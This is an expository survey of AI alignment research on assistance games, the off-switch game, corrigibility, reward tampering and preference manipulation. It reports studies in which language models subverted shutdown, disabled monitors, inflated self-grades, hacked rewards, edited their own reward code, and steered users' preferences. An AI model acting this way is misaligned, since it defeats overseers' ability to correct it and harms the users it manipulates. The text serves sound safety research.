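In practice, people and assistants usually have to work out their conventions as they go. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a game that repeats for T rounds. In each round the person sees her current preference and acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both receive the same reward. The paper compares their total reward with that of the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight.

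With ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, there are about 30 billion pairs of policies, but the problem has a useful structure. The assistant's policy is like a menu with one response for each action the person might take, and she selects a response by choosing her action. A new response adds less value when the menu already has many good ones. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use these diminishing returns to design algorithms for both players whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the game.

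The algorithms guarantee 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible total, minus a shortfall that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. If the person and the assistant learn without any prior agreement, the shortfall grows roughly as T^(3/4), so halving the shortfall per round takes about 16 times as many rounds. If they start with a shared codebook that links sequences of the person's actions to assistant policies, the shortfall grows roughly as T^(1/2), and halving it per round takes only 4 times as many.

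They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a share above 63 per cent unless RP and NP, two classes of problem that computer scientists expect to be different, are the same. This limit applies to the worst case, and many actual tasks may be easier.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues assume that the assistant sees the reward at the end of each round, which makes its problem much easier than inferring a hidden θ from noisy ratings. They also assume that the person's preferences can change from round to round, but not in response to what has happened in the game. They prove that if preferences do respond, there are fundamental limits on what the person and the assistant can learn.

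### The value of a veto

Assistance games also give an agent a reason to accept being switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) considers a robot that could take an action worth θ to a person. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

A rational person allows the action only if θ is positive, so waiting is worth the average of max(θ, 0). Without her, the best the robot can do is act if its estimate m is positive and switch itself off otherwise. The value of her veto is the difference:

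Δ = E[max(θ, 0)] − max(m, 0)

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that θ could have either sign. The robot accepts her veto because it expects her to use it only when the action would be bad for her. For a Gaussian belief with standard deviation s = √P,

Δ = s[φ(z) − z(1 − Φ(z))], with z = |m|/s

where φ is the standard bell curve and Φ(z) is the area under it to the left of z.

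People also make mistakes. Suppose she presses the wrong button with probability ε, whatever the stakes. If m is positive, waiting beats acting at once only if ε is less than Δ/(m + 2Δ). The table shows both quantities for m = 1.

| Standard deviation of the belief | Value of a veto | Highest error rate at which waiting pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 7.1% |
| 0.71 | 0.025 | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.4% |
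| 0.25 | 0.000002 | 0.0002% |

The surer the robot is of θ, the more reliable the person must be before it will wait for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same trade-off in a different model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. They point out that the trade-off is sometimes desirable, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off.

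As the filter converges, the agent moves down this table. With the earlier numbers for a constant θ (P₀ = 1 and σ = 2), the standard deviation falls to 0.5 after 12 units of time and to 0.25 after 60. The estimate may move as this happens, but Δ never exceeds about 0.4 times the standard deviation, so it goes to zero wherever the estimate settles. If θ wanders, the variance has a floor, and so does the value of a veto. At m = 1, the earlier variance floors of 0.5 and 0.2 give veto values of 0.025 and 0.002.

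Asking also takes up the person's time. If each question reduces the reward by 0.01 and the estimate stays at 1, an agent that assumes a constant θ stops asking after about 8 units of time. An agent with a variance floor of 0.5 never stops, but one with a floor of 0.2 eventually does.

### When the agent has nothing left to learn

If the agent's model is right, it stops asking only when the person would almost never say no. A wrong model can also lead it to stop asking. The agent defers because the person's decisions are evidence about θ. Once it has taken in all the evidence it expects to get from her, it no longer has a reason to let her overrule it, even if it has reached the wrong conclusion. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

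The earlier example of the compliments shows how. The true θ is −0.5, but the inflated ratings bring the assistant's estimate to 0.3. After about 1,600 units of time, the estimate's standard deviation is 0.05. If each quick draft is worth θ to her, a veto would be worth 0.5 per draft because she would reject every one, but the assistant estimates the veto's value at almost zero.

Suppose the assistant also believes that she presses the wrong button 1 per cent of the time. It then expects to lose 0.003 per draft to mistaken vetoes if it waits for her approval, so it sends the drafts without asking. If it did ask, and she rejected one, it would put the chance that she meant it at about one in ten million. Six rejections in a row would be enough to change its behaviour, but it never sees them because it never asks.

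An agent might also stop deferring before it has finished learning. In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the only source of information about θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needs from those sources and then decide for itself. An assistant that could read all of a user's old emails might be able to do this. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the lack of other sources as a further condition for deference, alongside well-calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational person.

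*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes scenarios in which programmers' mistakes in the reward function remove the agent's incentive to follow shutdown commands. The standard argument for deference requires the entire prior and reward function to be correct. Carey argues that researchers should look for systems that obey under weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small, verified module.

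Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, which developed both games, has studied the same weakness. "The Off-Switch Game" warns that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. In his thesis, Hadfield-Menell shows that a robot whose model leaves out something the person cares about can keep making mistakes indefinitely. His proposals include treating the objective designers write down as evidence about the one they intended, and letting people revise the robot's incentives over time. These measures make a confident mistake less likely, but an agent that makes one still has no reason to defer.

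A designer could keep the agent somewhat uncertain by having it assume that θ wanders, even if θ probably doesn't. In the compliments example, a variance floor of 0.2 would raise the assistant's own estimate of the value of a veto to 0.067. It would then wait for the user's approval as long as it thought her error rate was below about 15 per cent, and her rejections would soon reveal the problem. But it would also keep asking about things it had already got right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot creates the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that exaggerating the uncertainty reduces that value more when the robot has many actions to choose from.

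Later work has extended the original result and found exceptions to it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that a robot always stays under the supervision of a fully rational person, but stays under the supervision of a person with limited rationality only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what she wants. The paper adds that people can look irrational when they aren't. Someone forced to choose between two options she can't compare may choose differently each time, and the robot may mistake this for unreliable judgement.

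*The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a result by Garber and colleagues that even an agent with the right goals may resist shutdown if it has private information. For instance, an assistant might know that a deadline has moved earlier and expect the user, who doesn't know, to stop it from sending a document in time. The assistant may be right that stopping it would be a mistake, but the user can't tell its good reasons from bad ones.

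*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) raises the more basic objection that the off-switch result applies only to an agent already trying to maximise a person's utility. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an agent has this aim. Benavoli and colleagues cite tests in which language models, including GPT-5, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most of the models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which usually takes precedence over other input.

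Several of these papers therefore propose making obedience to shutdown a separate requirement. Benavoli and colleagues give the shutdown instruction lexical priority, so that no gain on the task can outweigh it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a small set of utilities guarantees this kind of obedience in a one-round version of Garber's game. *Corrigibility Transformation* shows how to modify any goal so that the agent accepts shutdown. With a rule like this, the agent shuts down even when it is sure that the person is wrong, so her control no longer depends on Δ. The designers must then ensure that the agent neither prevents her from giving the instruction nor manipulates her into giving it.

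## The case for securing the learning process first

A better filter or a better planner won't help an agent whose actions can steer what it learns about its goal. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) therefore examines whether the agent can influence its reward estimate before examining how it should act on one. Designers usually learn a reward function first and optimise it afterwards, but the paper considers an agent that does both at once, over a single lifetime. Such an agent can optimise the person's feedback, and it will score better if it ends up with an easy goal.

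### A child asks for career advice

The running example is a child who can't decide between banking and medicine, asks one parent, and takes the answer as final. The reward function R_B rewards becoming a banker, and R_D rewards becoming a doctor. Banking is easier, so the child can earn a reward of 10 under R_B but only 1 under R_D.

In general, a learning process is a rule that takes the complete history h of the agent's actions and observations and gives a probability P(R | h) to each possible reward function R. The agent chooses its policy to maximise the expected value of

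Σ P(R | h) R(h)

The reward function that the agent ends up with therefore scores everything it did, including the actions that led it to that reward function.

The child always adopts the answer of whichever parent it asks. Whether this counts as learning depends on what the parents would say. Suppose first that the mother would certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that the child knows this. The child then chooses its reward function by choosing whom to ask. This process is riggable because the expected reward function depends on the child's policy.

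Now suppose each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. Whichever parent the child asks, the expected reward function is the average, (R_B + R_D)/2. A process is unriggable if, from any point in the history, the expected reward function is the same under every policy.

Finally, suppose the parents always agree on a career, but the child doesn't know which one. Either parent's answer then reveals a fact about the world that asking can't change. A learning process is uninfluenceable if a fixed rule assigns reward functions to possible worlds and the agent gets its probabilities by Bayesian updating about which world it is in.

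The child with two independent parents fails this stricter test. In the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking her makes the child certain of R_B, and asking him makes the child certain of R_D. A fixed rule would have to assign probability 1 to both reward functions in that world. Ryan Carey, commenting on Armstrong (2020) in *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms*, suggests an analogy with treatment effects. An unriggable process is like a drug that has no effect on average but may still help some patients and harm others, while an uninfluenceable process is like a drug that has no effect on anyone.

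### Losing out under every goal

A riggable process can lead an agent to do something that is worse under every goal it is considering. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because a banker's reward of 10 − 1 = 9 is better than the 1 available to a doctor. Yet asking the father would have scored 1 more under both R_B and R_D. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, which means choosing one policy when another is sure to do better under every reward function the process could select.

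An optimal agent with an unriggable learning process never chooses a policy that is certain to do worse than another under every reward function. Suppose policy A's worst result is better than policy B's best under every reward function. For each reward function, pick a threshold between those two results. An average of reward functions then has the averaged threshold, with A's results still above it and B's below. Because the process is unriggable, A and B lead to the same expected reward function, so the same threshold applies to both. A therefore has the higher value, and B can't be optimal.

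The companion theorem is that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions would make the optimal agent sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling replaces each reward function with another while preserving weighted averages. To build one, Armstrong and colleagues find the last point in the history at which two actions, a and a′, lead to different expected reward functions. They choose new reward functions that all pay exactly 1 more after a′ than after a, and set the levels as follows:

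| | Pays after a | Pays after a′ |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward function if the agent takes a | 1 | 2 |
| Expected reward function if the agent takes a′ | −1 | 0 |

The agent compares 1 with 0 and takes a, although a′ has a higher reward in both rows. The theorem implies that nothing in the learning rule prevents such a choice, not that every riggable process leads to one. The designer therefore has to rely on the particular rewards being harmless.

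According to a third theorem, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function after every history, and therefore the same optimal behaviour, provided that the set of possible worlds is large enough. The proof starts from the expected reward function before any observations, which is (R_B + R_D)/2 for the child with independent parents. Hearing "banker" from either parent shifts it by (R_B − R_D)/2, and hearing "doctor" by the opposite amount. Armstrong and colleagues give each world the starting average plus the shifts from all the answers in that world, including answers to questions the agent never asks. Since the process is unriggable, the shifts from unasked questions average to zero, leaving only the shift from the answer the agent heard.

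The construction gives 3/2 R_B − 1/2 R_D in the world where both parents would say "banker", and the plain average of R_B and R_D in the world where they disagree. A child who hears "banker" from the mother considers these two worlds equally likely, and the average of their reward functions is R_B, as it should be. But the reward function in the first world penalises success as a doctor, which neither parent asked for. In some cases the construction also needs impossible worlds, such as one where asking a question changes an answer a parent has already written down. The theorem shows that the two conditions are mathematically close, but the facts the agent is supposedly learning may be artificial.

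### Why no policy can push a correct estimate

A filter with the right model satisfies the stricter condition as long as the world fixes θ. Let the signal be

dY = h(u)θ dt + σ(u) dW

where h and σ are known functions of the action. Setting h = 1 gives the basic signal, and h = u gives one that carries no information unless the agent acts. For a Gaussian belief, the filter is

dm = (Ph/σ²)(dY − hm dt)

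and substituting the signal into the innovation gives

dY − hm dt = h(θ − m) dt + σ dW

As before, the error θ − m and the new noise dW both average zero given everything the agent has observed. The agent chooses u from past observations, so P, h and σ are already known when the next innovation arrives, and the gain doesn't depend on that innovation's sign. The expected value of dm is therefore zero at every moment, so the expected future value of m equals its present value under every policy, which means m is a martingale.

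The result does not need a Gaussian prior. Cohen and colleagues use the standard lemma that the innovations, divided by the noise level, are a Brownian motion under every control they admit. The same reasoning applies to the probability of any statement about θ, such as "θ is positive", so no policy can shift any of these probabilities in expectation. If θ changes on its own, the agent may expect m to drift back towards a long-run average, but it expects the same drift under every policy.

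Actions still affect how far the estimate will move. In the earlier two-draft example, with m = 0 and P = 4, the standard version leaves the estimate at 0, while the best probe moves it by a random amount with mean 0 and variance 3. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post that introduces the paper by Armstrong and colleagues, makes the same distinction with a coin that has already landed. Looking at the coin can make an agent certain of heads or tails but doesn't change the expected answer, whereas setting it to heads does.

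### When the estimate becomes the reward

The proof assumes that θ is a fact about the user and that m estimates it. A designer might instead define what the user wants as the filter's output, so that the loss on each of the two drafts becomes (u − m′)², where m′ is the estimate after her rating. The assistant would then set the second draft to m′ and record no loss on it. The expected loss on the first draft would be u² plus the variance of m′. The next table compares this with the true expected loss, measured against θ.

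| First draft | Total loss measured against m′ | Total loss measured against θ |
|---|---|---|
| Standard version, u = 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Best probe, u ≈ 0.87 | 3.75 | 5.75 |

With m′ as the definition, the assistant sends the standard version and learns nothing. For each draft, its calculation leaves out the variance that remains after the rating, which is the loss that probing would have reduced. The filter is still correct and m′ still averages 0, but the average of (u − m′)² depends on how much m′ varies, which the assistant controls. The process is therefore riggable even though the mean estimate isn't. If the reward were linear in θ, replacing θ with m′ would make no difference here.

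A mistake in the filter would make matters worse. Suppose the filter ignores the effect of compliments on ratings, but the assistant has learned from experience that compliments raise ratings. From the assistant's point of view, the innovation now includes an extra term, b dt, whose average isn't zero. With the earlier numbers, four units of compliments would raise the expected estimate by 0.4. If the assistant's reward for each quick draft were m, it would have a reason to keep giving compliments.

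### A chess player that prefers to lose

Even when no policy can change the expected reward function, an agent can reverse what it learns. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin flip decides whether an agent plays chess as white (heads) or black (tails), and its reward is 1 if its side wins. Before the flip, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides, so that its reward is 1 if its opponent wins.

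Each reward function has a probability of one half with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap, the agent is rewarded when the side it plays loses. Losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so it swaps. An uninfluenceable process rules this out because heads must give the same reward function whatever the agent did beforehand.

The drafting assistant would have a similar opportunity if it could swap the labels on the "too hasty" and "too slow" buttons. Suppose θ is equally likely to be 1 or −1. A filter that didn't know about the swap would still produce estimates that average 0, but each would tend to have the wrong sign. Checking that m is a martingale would not reveal this, so the designer also has to check that m goes up when θ is positive and down when it is negative.

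### What the answer would have been

Armstrong and colleagues offer a remedy that makes any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose an agent must maximise the reward function written in an envelope. If someone wrote it an hour ago, the agent can't affect it. If the envelope will be filled an hour from now, the agent can write the message itself. But if the agent must maximise the reward function that would have been in the envelope had the agent never been switched on, writing the message is useless, because it gives no evidence about what would otherwise have been there.

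To apply this, the designer picks a default policy, such as doing nothing or asking one particular person. For each possible world, the agent works out which reward functions the original learning process would have selected under the default policy, and with what probabilities. It then uses its real observations to infer which world it is in. Because the default policy is fixed, the agent's actual choices can help it learn these probabilities but can't change them.

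Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a simulated four-by-three grid world. From its starting square, the agent can go north to collect money, worth 10 under R_B, or south to a stethoscope, worth 1 under R_D. The father is one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1. Until the agent asks a parent, its reward is an equal mixture of R_B and R_D. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to walk to the mother, so its goal is whatever she would say, and that goal also determines the "true" reward in the results. They trained each agent 1,000 times with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each situation by trial and error.

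| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Standard agent's own score | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
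| Always the same, either answer equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent has learned what the mother will say, but its reward function doesn't change until it hears her, so it makes a trip to ask her. It would have done better under either reward function by going straight to the money. In the second case, it avoids asking because the answer would replace a mixture worth about 5 with a goal worth about 1. In the third, it asks the father because he is closer, and ends up with the wrong goal whenever he and the mother disagree.

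The true scores in the second and third cases depend on choosing the mother as the authority. Armstrong and colleagues judge the counterfactual agent by the same standard it optimises, so it will do well if it learns properly. If the father were the authority, the standard agent would have the right goal in the third case. The pointless trip in the first case is stronger evidence, because it wastes reward whichever parent is right.

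An AI can also refuse to ask because of a rule that sounds careful. *Learning and manipulating learning* describes an AI that must find out whether people want cake or death by asking two guards, one of whom always lies. It is told to work out which guard is honest and, once it is certain, to treat his answer as the truth. If the AI expects the honest guard to say "cake" but finds death easier to deliver, it can avoid ever becoming certain. Asking a guard at random and taking his answer as final can teach the AI the wrong thing, but it is a proper learning process because the AI can't control what it learns.

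### The price of a fixed answer

The counterfactual agent needs a causal model good enough to predict what people would have said if it had behaved differently. For the drafting assistant, the default policy might be to send drafts without compliments. To work out how the user would have rated those drafts, the assistant must either know how its compliments affected her ratings or have enough ratings from before it started complimenting her. Predicting the counterfactual can also take a lot of computation.

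*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) identifies a further drawback, which is that the agent may ignore a real correction if the person would not have made it under the default policy. For example, a user might discover that she dislikes quick drafts only after the assistant sends her one. If the default policy would never have sent it, the assistant would disregard her objection.

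Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process must therefore define much of it rigorously in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromises that are "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and change.

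Making the learning process uninfluenceable doesn't guarantee a good result. In a comment on the post, Koen Holtman considers a process that always selects the same reward function, which counts the teacher's smiles. The agent can't influence which reward function it gets, but it has a strong incentive to give the teacher drugs that cause smiling. Holtman thinks the mathematical approach is probably a dead end unless it also separates the teacher's state of mind from the rest of the environment.

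### Tampering with the reward process

Standard reinforcement-learning theory places the mechanism that issues rewards outside the agent's environment. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that this assumption fails for a general-purpose agent, because the computer that stores its rewards is part of the world it acts in. The paper compares the agent to a bear cub that people train with fish. The training may stop working once the bear is an adult and understands its own strength.

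Everitt and colleagues analyse such cases with diagrams whose arrows show what causes what. An agent can have an incentive to influence something for the sake of its reward only if a chain of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to the reward. Even when there is such a chain, the incentive may not exist.

Their main example is another small grid, with rocks and diamonds to push into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds, but the agent's initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The user corrects it if the agent passes her square. The agent can also step on special squares that change its reward function directly. What it does depends on how it treats changes to its reward function:

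| What the agent maximises | What it does |
|---|---|
| The rewards it will actually receive | Makes both objects valuable and collects both |
| Its present reward function, while planning for later changes | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Its present reward function, while ignoring later changes | Lets the user correct it and collects diamonds |
| What the user intends, using her input as evidence | Goes to the user at once, then collects diamonds |
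| The reward function it would have had under a safe default policy | Collects diamonds |

The fourth row is the filtering approach, which Everitt and colleagues call direct learning. Armstrong shows that the uninfluenceable processes in the two papers have essentially the same structure. Everitt and colleagues prove that a direct learner's only reason to influence the user's input is to make it more informative about what she intends. They assume, among other things, that her input matters to the agent only as evidence about the reward. The agent could still seek better information by unpleasant means, such as interrogating her by force.

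A direct learner also depends heavily on its model of how the user's intentions produce her input. It never observes those intentions, so it can't learn this model from data and the designer has to supply it. A model of a reasonably rational user won't cover input that the agent has corrupted. A counterfactual agent avoids this problem if it can learn how people update its reward function and if they would update it the same way under the default policy.

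Everitt and colleagues suggest combining two of these designs. The agent would learn about the user's intentions but plan as if nobody would ever change the learning process itself, so it would have no reason to prevent a change. If the learning went wrong, the user could switch off that process and leave the agent with a fixed reward function.

An agent may also tamper with the information that goes into its reward function, leaving the function itself alone. In a variant of the grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its own camera. Everitt and colleagues discuss basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world rather than on the raw image. An agent that remembers taping up the pictures doesn't believe there are more diamonds. This solution works only if the reward function interprets the beliefs correctly. If further training changed how the agent encodes them,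 the same reward function could start to reward the opposite behaviour.

### Evidence from language models

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) tested what happens when a model's own estimate becomes its reward. They trained two models with seven to eight billion parameters to do a task and then grade their own work. In one version the grade was the reward. In another, the models still graded themselves, but the reward came from an outside measure of quality.

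When Llama-3.1-8B's own grades were its reward, it soon gave its summaries about 0.95 out of 1, while their measured quality was about 0.05. A version trained on the outside measure without self-grading reached a quality of about 0.20. On summaries, grades exceeded quality by about 0.92 when they determined the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't, so the link to reward accounts for about 0.37 of the gap and the rest is ordinary overconfidence. The inflation was much smaller, about 0.20, when the models classified film reviews, where the right answer is clearer.

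Africa and Ting also prove that if an action always gives the maximum reward of 1 and honest work earns at most r < 1, manipulation beats honest work by at least 1 − r at each choice, however much the agent values future reward. Their experiment made manipulation as easy as writing down a number, so it shows how strong the incentive is but not whether a model would find a way to manipulate its reward if doing so were harder.

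*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested language models on text versions of older safety gridworlds. In one, the agent should water tomatoes but can make dry ones look watered. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.3 on the reward it could observe and 3.4 on the hidden measure of what the designers wanted. Training smaller models further on the observed reward widened such gaps. The models were competent enough to find a rewarding strategy quickly, and they settled on it before discovering a safer one.

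The prompts didn't tell the models what the tasks were for, so some failures may reflect poor guesses about their purpose. In a boat-racing task, telling one model to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9 to 22, but another model scored 48 without being told. Good scores could also be accidental, as when one model accepted interruption because it mistook the interruption square for an object to collect.

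Evidence that models will rewrite their own reward functions is weaker. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, who trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to exploit. Some models then edited their own reward code without being trained to, though in fewer than 1 per cent of trials. Neither retraining nor training for harmlessness eliminated the behaviour. According to the review, such a series of tasks may not arise in normal training.

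### Removing the reason to steer

Some recent methods leave the learning process open to influence but remove the agent's reason to influence it. *MONA* (2025) trains an agent to maximise only its immediate reward plus a person's approval of its current action. The paper proves that such an agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner may have an incentive to control all of them. The agent therefore gains nothing by steering later feedback. But it also has no reason of its own to probe, since the benefit would come later, so it will run a useful experiment only if the person sees its value and approves.

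*Corrigibility Transformation* uses a different counterfactual from the one in the envelope example. The agent can refuse any change to its goal simply by choosing to, so it has no reason to spend effort preventing one. Its reward for an action is its own prediction of how well that action would serve the original goal if it refused all changes, plus a small bonus for accepting them. The agent receives this reward after choosing the action but before carrying it out, so the action cannot change the reward by interfering with the reward process.

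The paper tested the idea by describing the transformed goal in the prompts of three language models. The models had coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting flaws in the tests, and a monitor would shut them down if it detected a plan to do so. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so 73 per cent of the time under the original goal and 1 per cent under the transformed one. They still tried to exploit the tests in about nine cases out of ten. The transformed goal made the models accept correction but did not correct their aims. An agent with such a goal also has no special reason to seek correction, unless the original goal already rewards it for asking.

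## When the person's preferences move with the agent's actions

An agent can learn a user's preferences without bias and still change them. It then has to decide whether to serve her old preferences or her new ones.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) argue that no estimate of a person's preferences, however good, can settle what an agent should optimise when its actions change those preferences. They assume the agent already knows every set of preferences a person might come to have, and exactly how its actions would move her from one to another. Even then, they find no rule for choosing what to optimise that works well in all of their examples.

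An agent can hardly avoid this problem by asking carefully. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research showing that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their preferences were initially weak or uncertain. What people say they prefer also depends on whether they choose between the options, rate them or put a price on them. So an assistant that sends two drafts and asks which is better may help create the preference it meant to measure.

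### A reward function that changes

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues define a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, in which the person's reward parameter θ can change as well. It has a transition rule and a family of reward functions:

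T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

R_θ(s, a, s′)

The transition rule T gives the probability that action a takes the world from state s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′. R_θ is the reward that a person with parameter θ assigns to a step, including a step taken when she has a different θ. For example, a sober person can have firm views on what a friend should let him do when he is drunk. Carroll and colleagues let θ cover anything that affects a person's evaluations, including beliefs and emotions.

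A process is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal under R_θ for every θ that the person could reach. In their main example, a recommender system can show a user called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and leaving him alone turns him back. In his original state, Bob assigns 10 to being left alone and −100 to being shown the theories. As a conspiracy theorist, he assigns −100 to being left alone and 100 to being shown more. Over three rounds, the totals are:

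| Policy | Judged by the original Bob | Judged by Bob the conspiracy theorist | Judged by Bob as he is in each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never show the theories | 30 | −300 | 30 |
| Always show them | −300 | 300 | 100 |

An agent maximises the last column if it adds up Bob's satisfaction as he experiences it. Converting him loses 100 in the first round but gains 100 in each later round, so it is the best policy when there are three or more rounds.

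Most people would side with the original Bob, but the numbers don't explain why. Carroll and colleagues keep the same numbers and change the story. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She hates being nudged while she is tired, but once exercise has energised her, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she won't feel like it. Many people would now side with the energised Diana. Since the two problems are mathematically identical, a formula based only on states, probabilities and rewards cannot favour both the original Bob and the energised Diana.

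Even if the rewards are right, the totals of 100 and 30 show that Bob is better off converted only if one unit of reward means the same to both Bobs. If the original Bob knew that someone would add up the numbers, he could report −1,000 to protect himself, and the conspiracy theorist could raise his own figure in response. Adding rewards across time can even favor an action that the person never prefers. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a person assigns 5 to being left alone and 0 to being influenced. After being influenced, she assigns 25 and 20. She prefers being left alone in both states, but over ten rounds the agent collects 185 by influencing her in every round except the last, and only 50 by leaving her alone.

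Making θ part of the state and writing one reward function that depends on it does not help either. If that function uses the person's current θ, it is the same as the sum in the table's last column. If it uses some other θ, the designer still has to choose which one.

### Eight ways to score a changing person

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, each of which makes that choice differently.

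| Objective | Whose preferences count | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | The agent gains by making her easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Anything she wanted earlier stops counting |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | The agent may hold her to views she would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the agent | The agent can't help her improve on them, and may still influence her |
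| Constrained real-time reward | Her current ones, if they evolve as they would have without the agent | Often only inaction qualifies |
| Myopic reward | Her current ones, for the next step only | Some influence pays off at once, and the agent can't plan |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Someone has to pick it, and pursuing it may change her |
| ParetoUD | All those she could reach, each of which must find the agent no worse than inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

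Several existing methods come close to one of these. A recommender system trained to maximise clicks over time roughly follows real-time reward. Standard chatbot training on human comparisons is closer to final reward, because people judge a reply after it has affected them. With final reward, converting Bob is worthwhile even in a single round, because he is already a conspiracy theorist when he gives his verdict.

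Initial reward doesn't always remove the agent's motive to influence the person, as an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows. Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy, but he does nothing about it. An assistant could motivate him. Once he is a poet, he hates the life and assigns −10 to every further step of it. An agent that scores everything by his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. An agent that uses natural shifts does the same, because Derek would have kept the ambition without it.

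Carroll and colleagues' own proposal is ParetoUD, short for "Pareto-unambiguous desirability". The agent considers only policies that every reachable version of the person rates at least as highly as inaction, and it picks one that no other such policy improves on. This protects Bob, but it also stops the trainer from ever nudging Diana. Kanwal and Tran object that inaction always passes the test, so in practice the rule would often recommend it. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is conservative, and say that if only inaction passes, designers might ask whether to build the agent at all.

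### A theorem that holds and an agent that manipulates

The classical separation theorem can apply exactly to an agent that changes the person it serves. Let x be the assistant's current setting and θ the quicker one its user wants. The assistant can move its own setting towards hers, at rate u, or move her target towards its own, at rate v, perhaps by praising the drafts it already produces:

dx = u dt

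dθ = −v dt + η dB

Her ratings are a noisy signal of θ, as before. The cost is (x − θ)² plus the effort of each kind of change. The system is linear, and the assistant knows v and can allow for it, so its actions don't affect P. Because the cost is also quadratic, the best rule is to act on the mean from a Kalman-Bucy filter.

A single step is enough to show what that optimal rule does. Suppose the estimated gap is 2, changing the setting costs u², and changing the user's target costs only 0.25v². The expected cost is

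(2 − u − v)² + u² + 0.25v² + P

Setting the derivatives with respect to u and v to zero gives u = 2 − u − v and v = 4(2 − u − v). Therefore v = 4u, so u = 1/3 and v = 4/3. The assistant closes most of the gap, and 80 per cent of the adjustment comes from changing the user.

| | Change in the assistant's setting | Change in her target | Cost measured against her new target | Cost measured against her original target |
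|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence allowed | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 3.33 |
| Influence forbidden | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The table includes effort but leaves out P, which only adds the same amount to every entry. An assistant that knew θ exactly would choose the same u and v, so better ratings or a better filter would not change the choice. The agent's estimate of what the person wants is accurate, but the agent is changing what the person wants, whereas in a riggable learning process it steers the estimate.

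If the cost of changing her target is cv², the share of the adjustment that comes from changing her is 1/(1 + c), which is one half at c = 1 and 20 per cent at c = 4. The same split holds at every moment of a longer task, as long as the cost depends only on the gap and on effort. A designer can make the influence as small as they like by raising c, but they can't learn from the user's ratings what c ought to be. If the designer doesn't set c, the assistant will count only the effort that persuasion takes, which may be very little for a chatbot.

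### Limiting the agent's influence

Shortening the agent's planning horizon sometimes helps. An agent that plans only two rounds ahead does not influence Bob, because the first round's loss cancels the second round's gain. Carroll and colleagues also prove a converse for deterministic settings where θ has two possible values and cannot change back. If the average reward after influence can exceed any available without it, a long enough horizon makes influence optimal under real-time reward.

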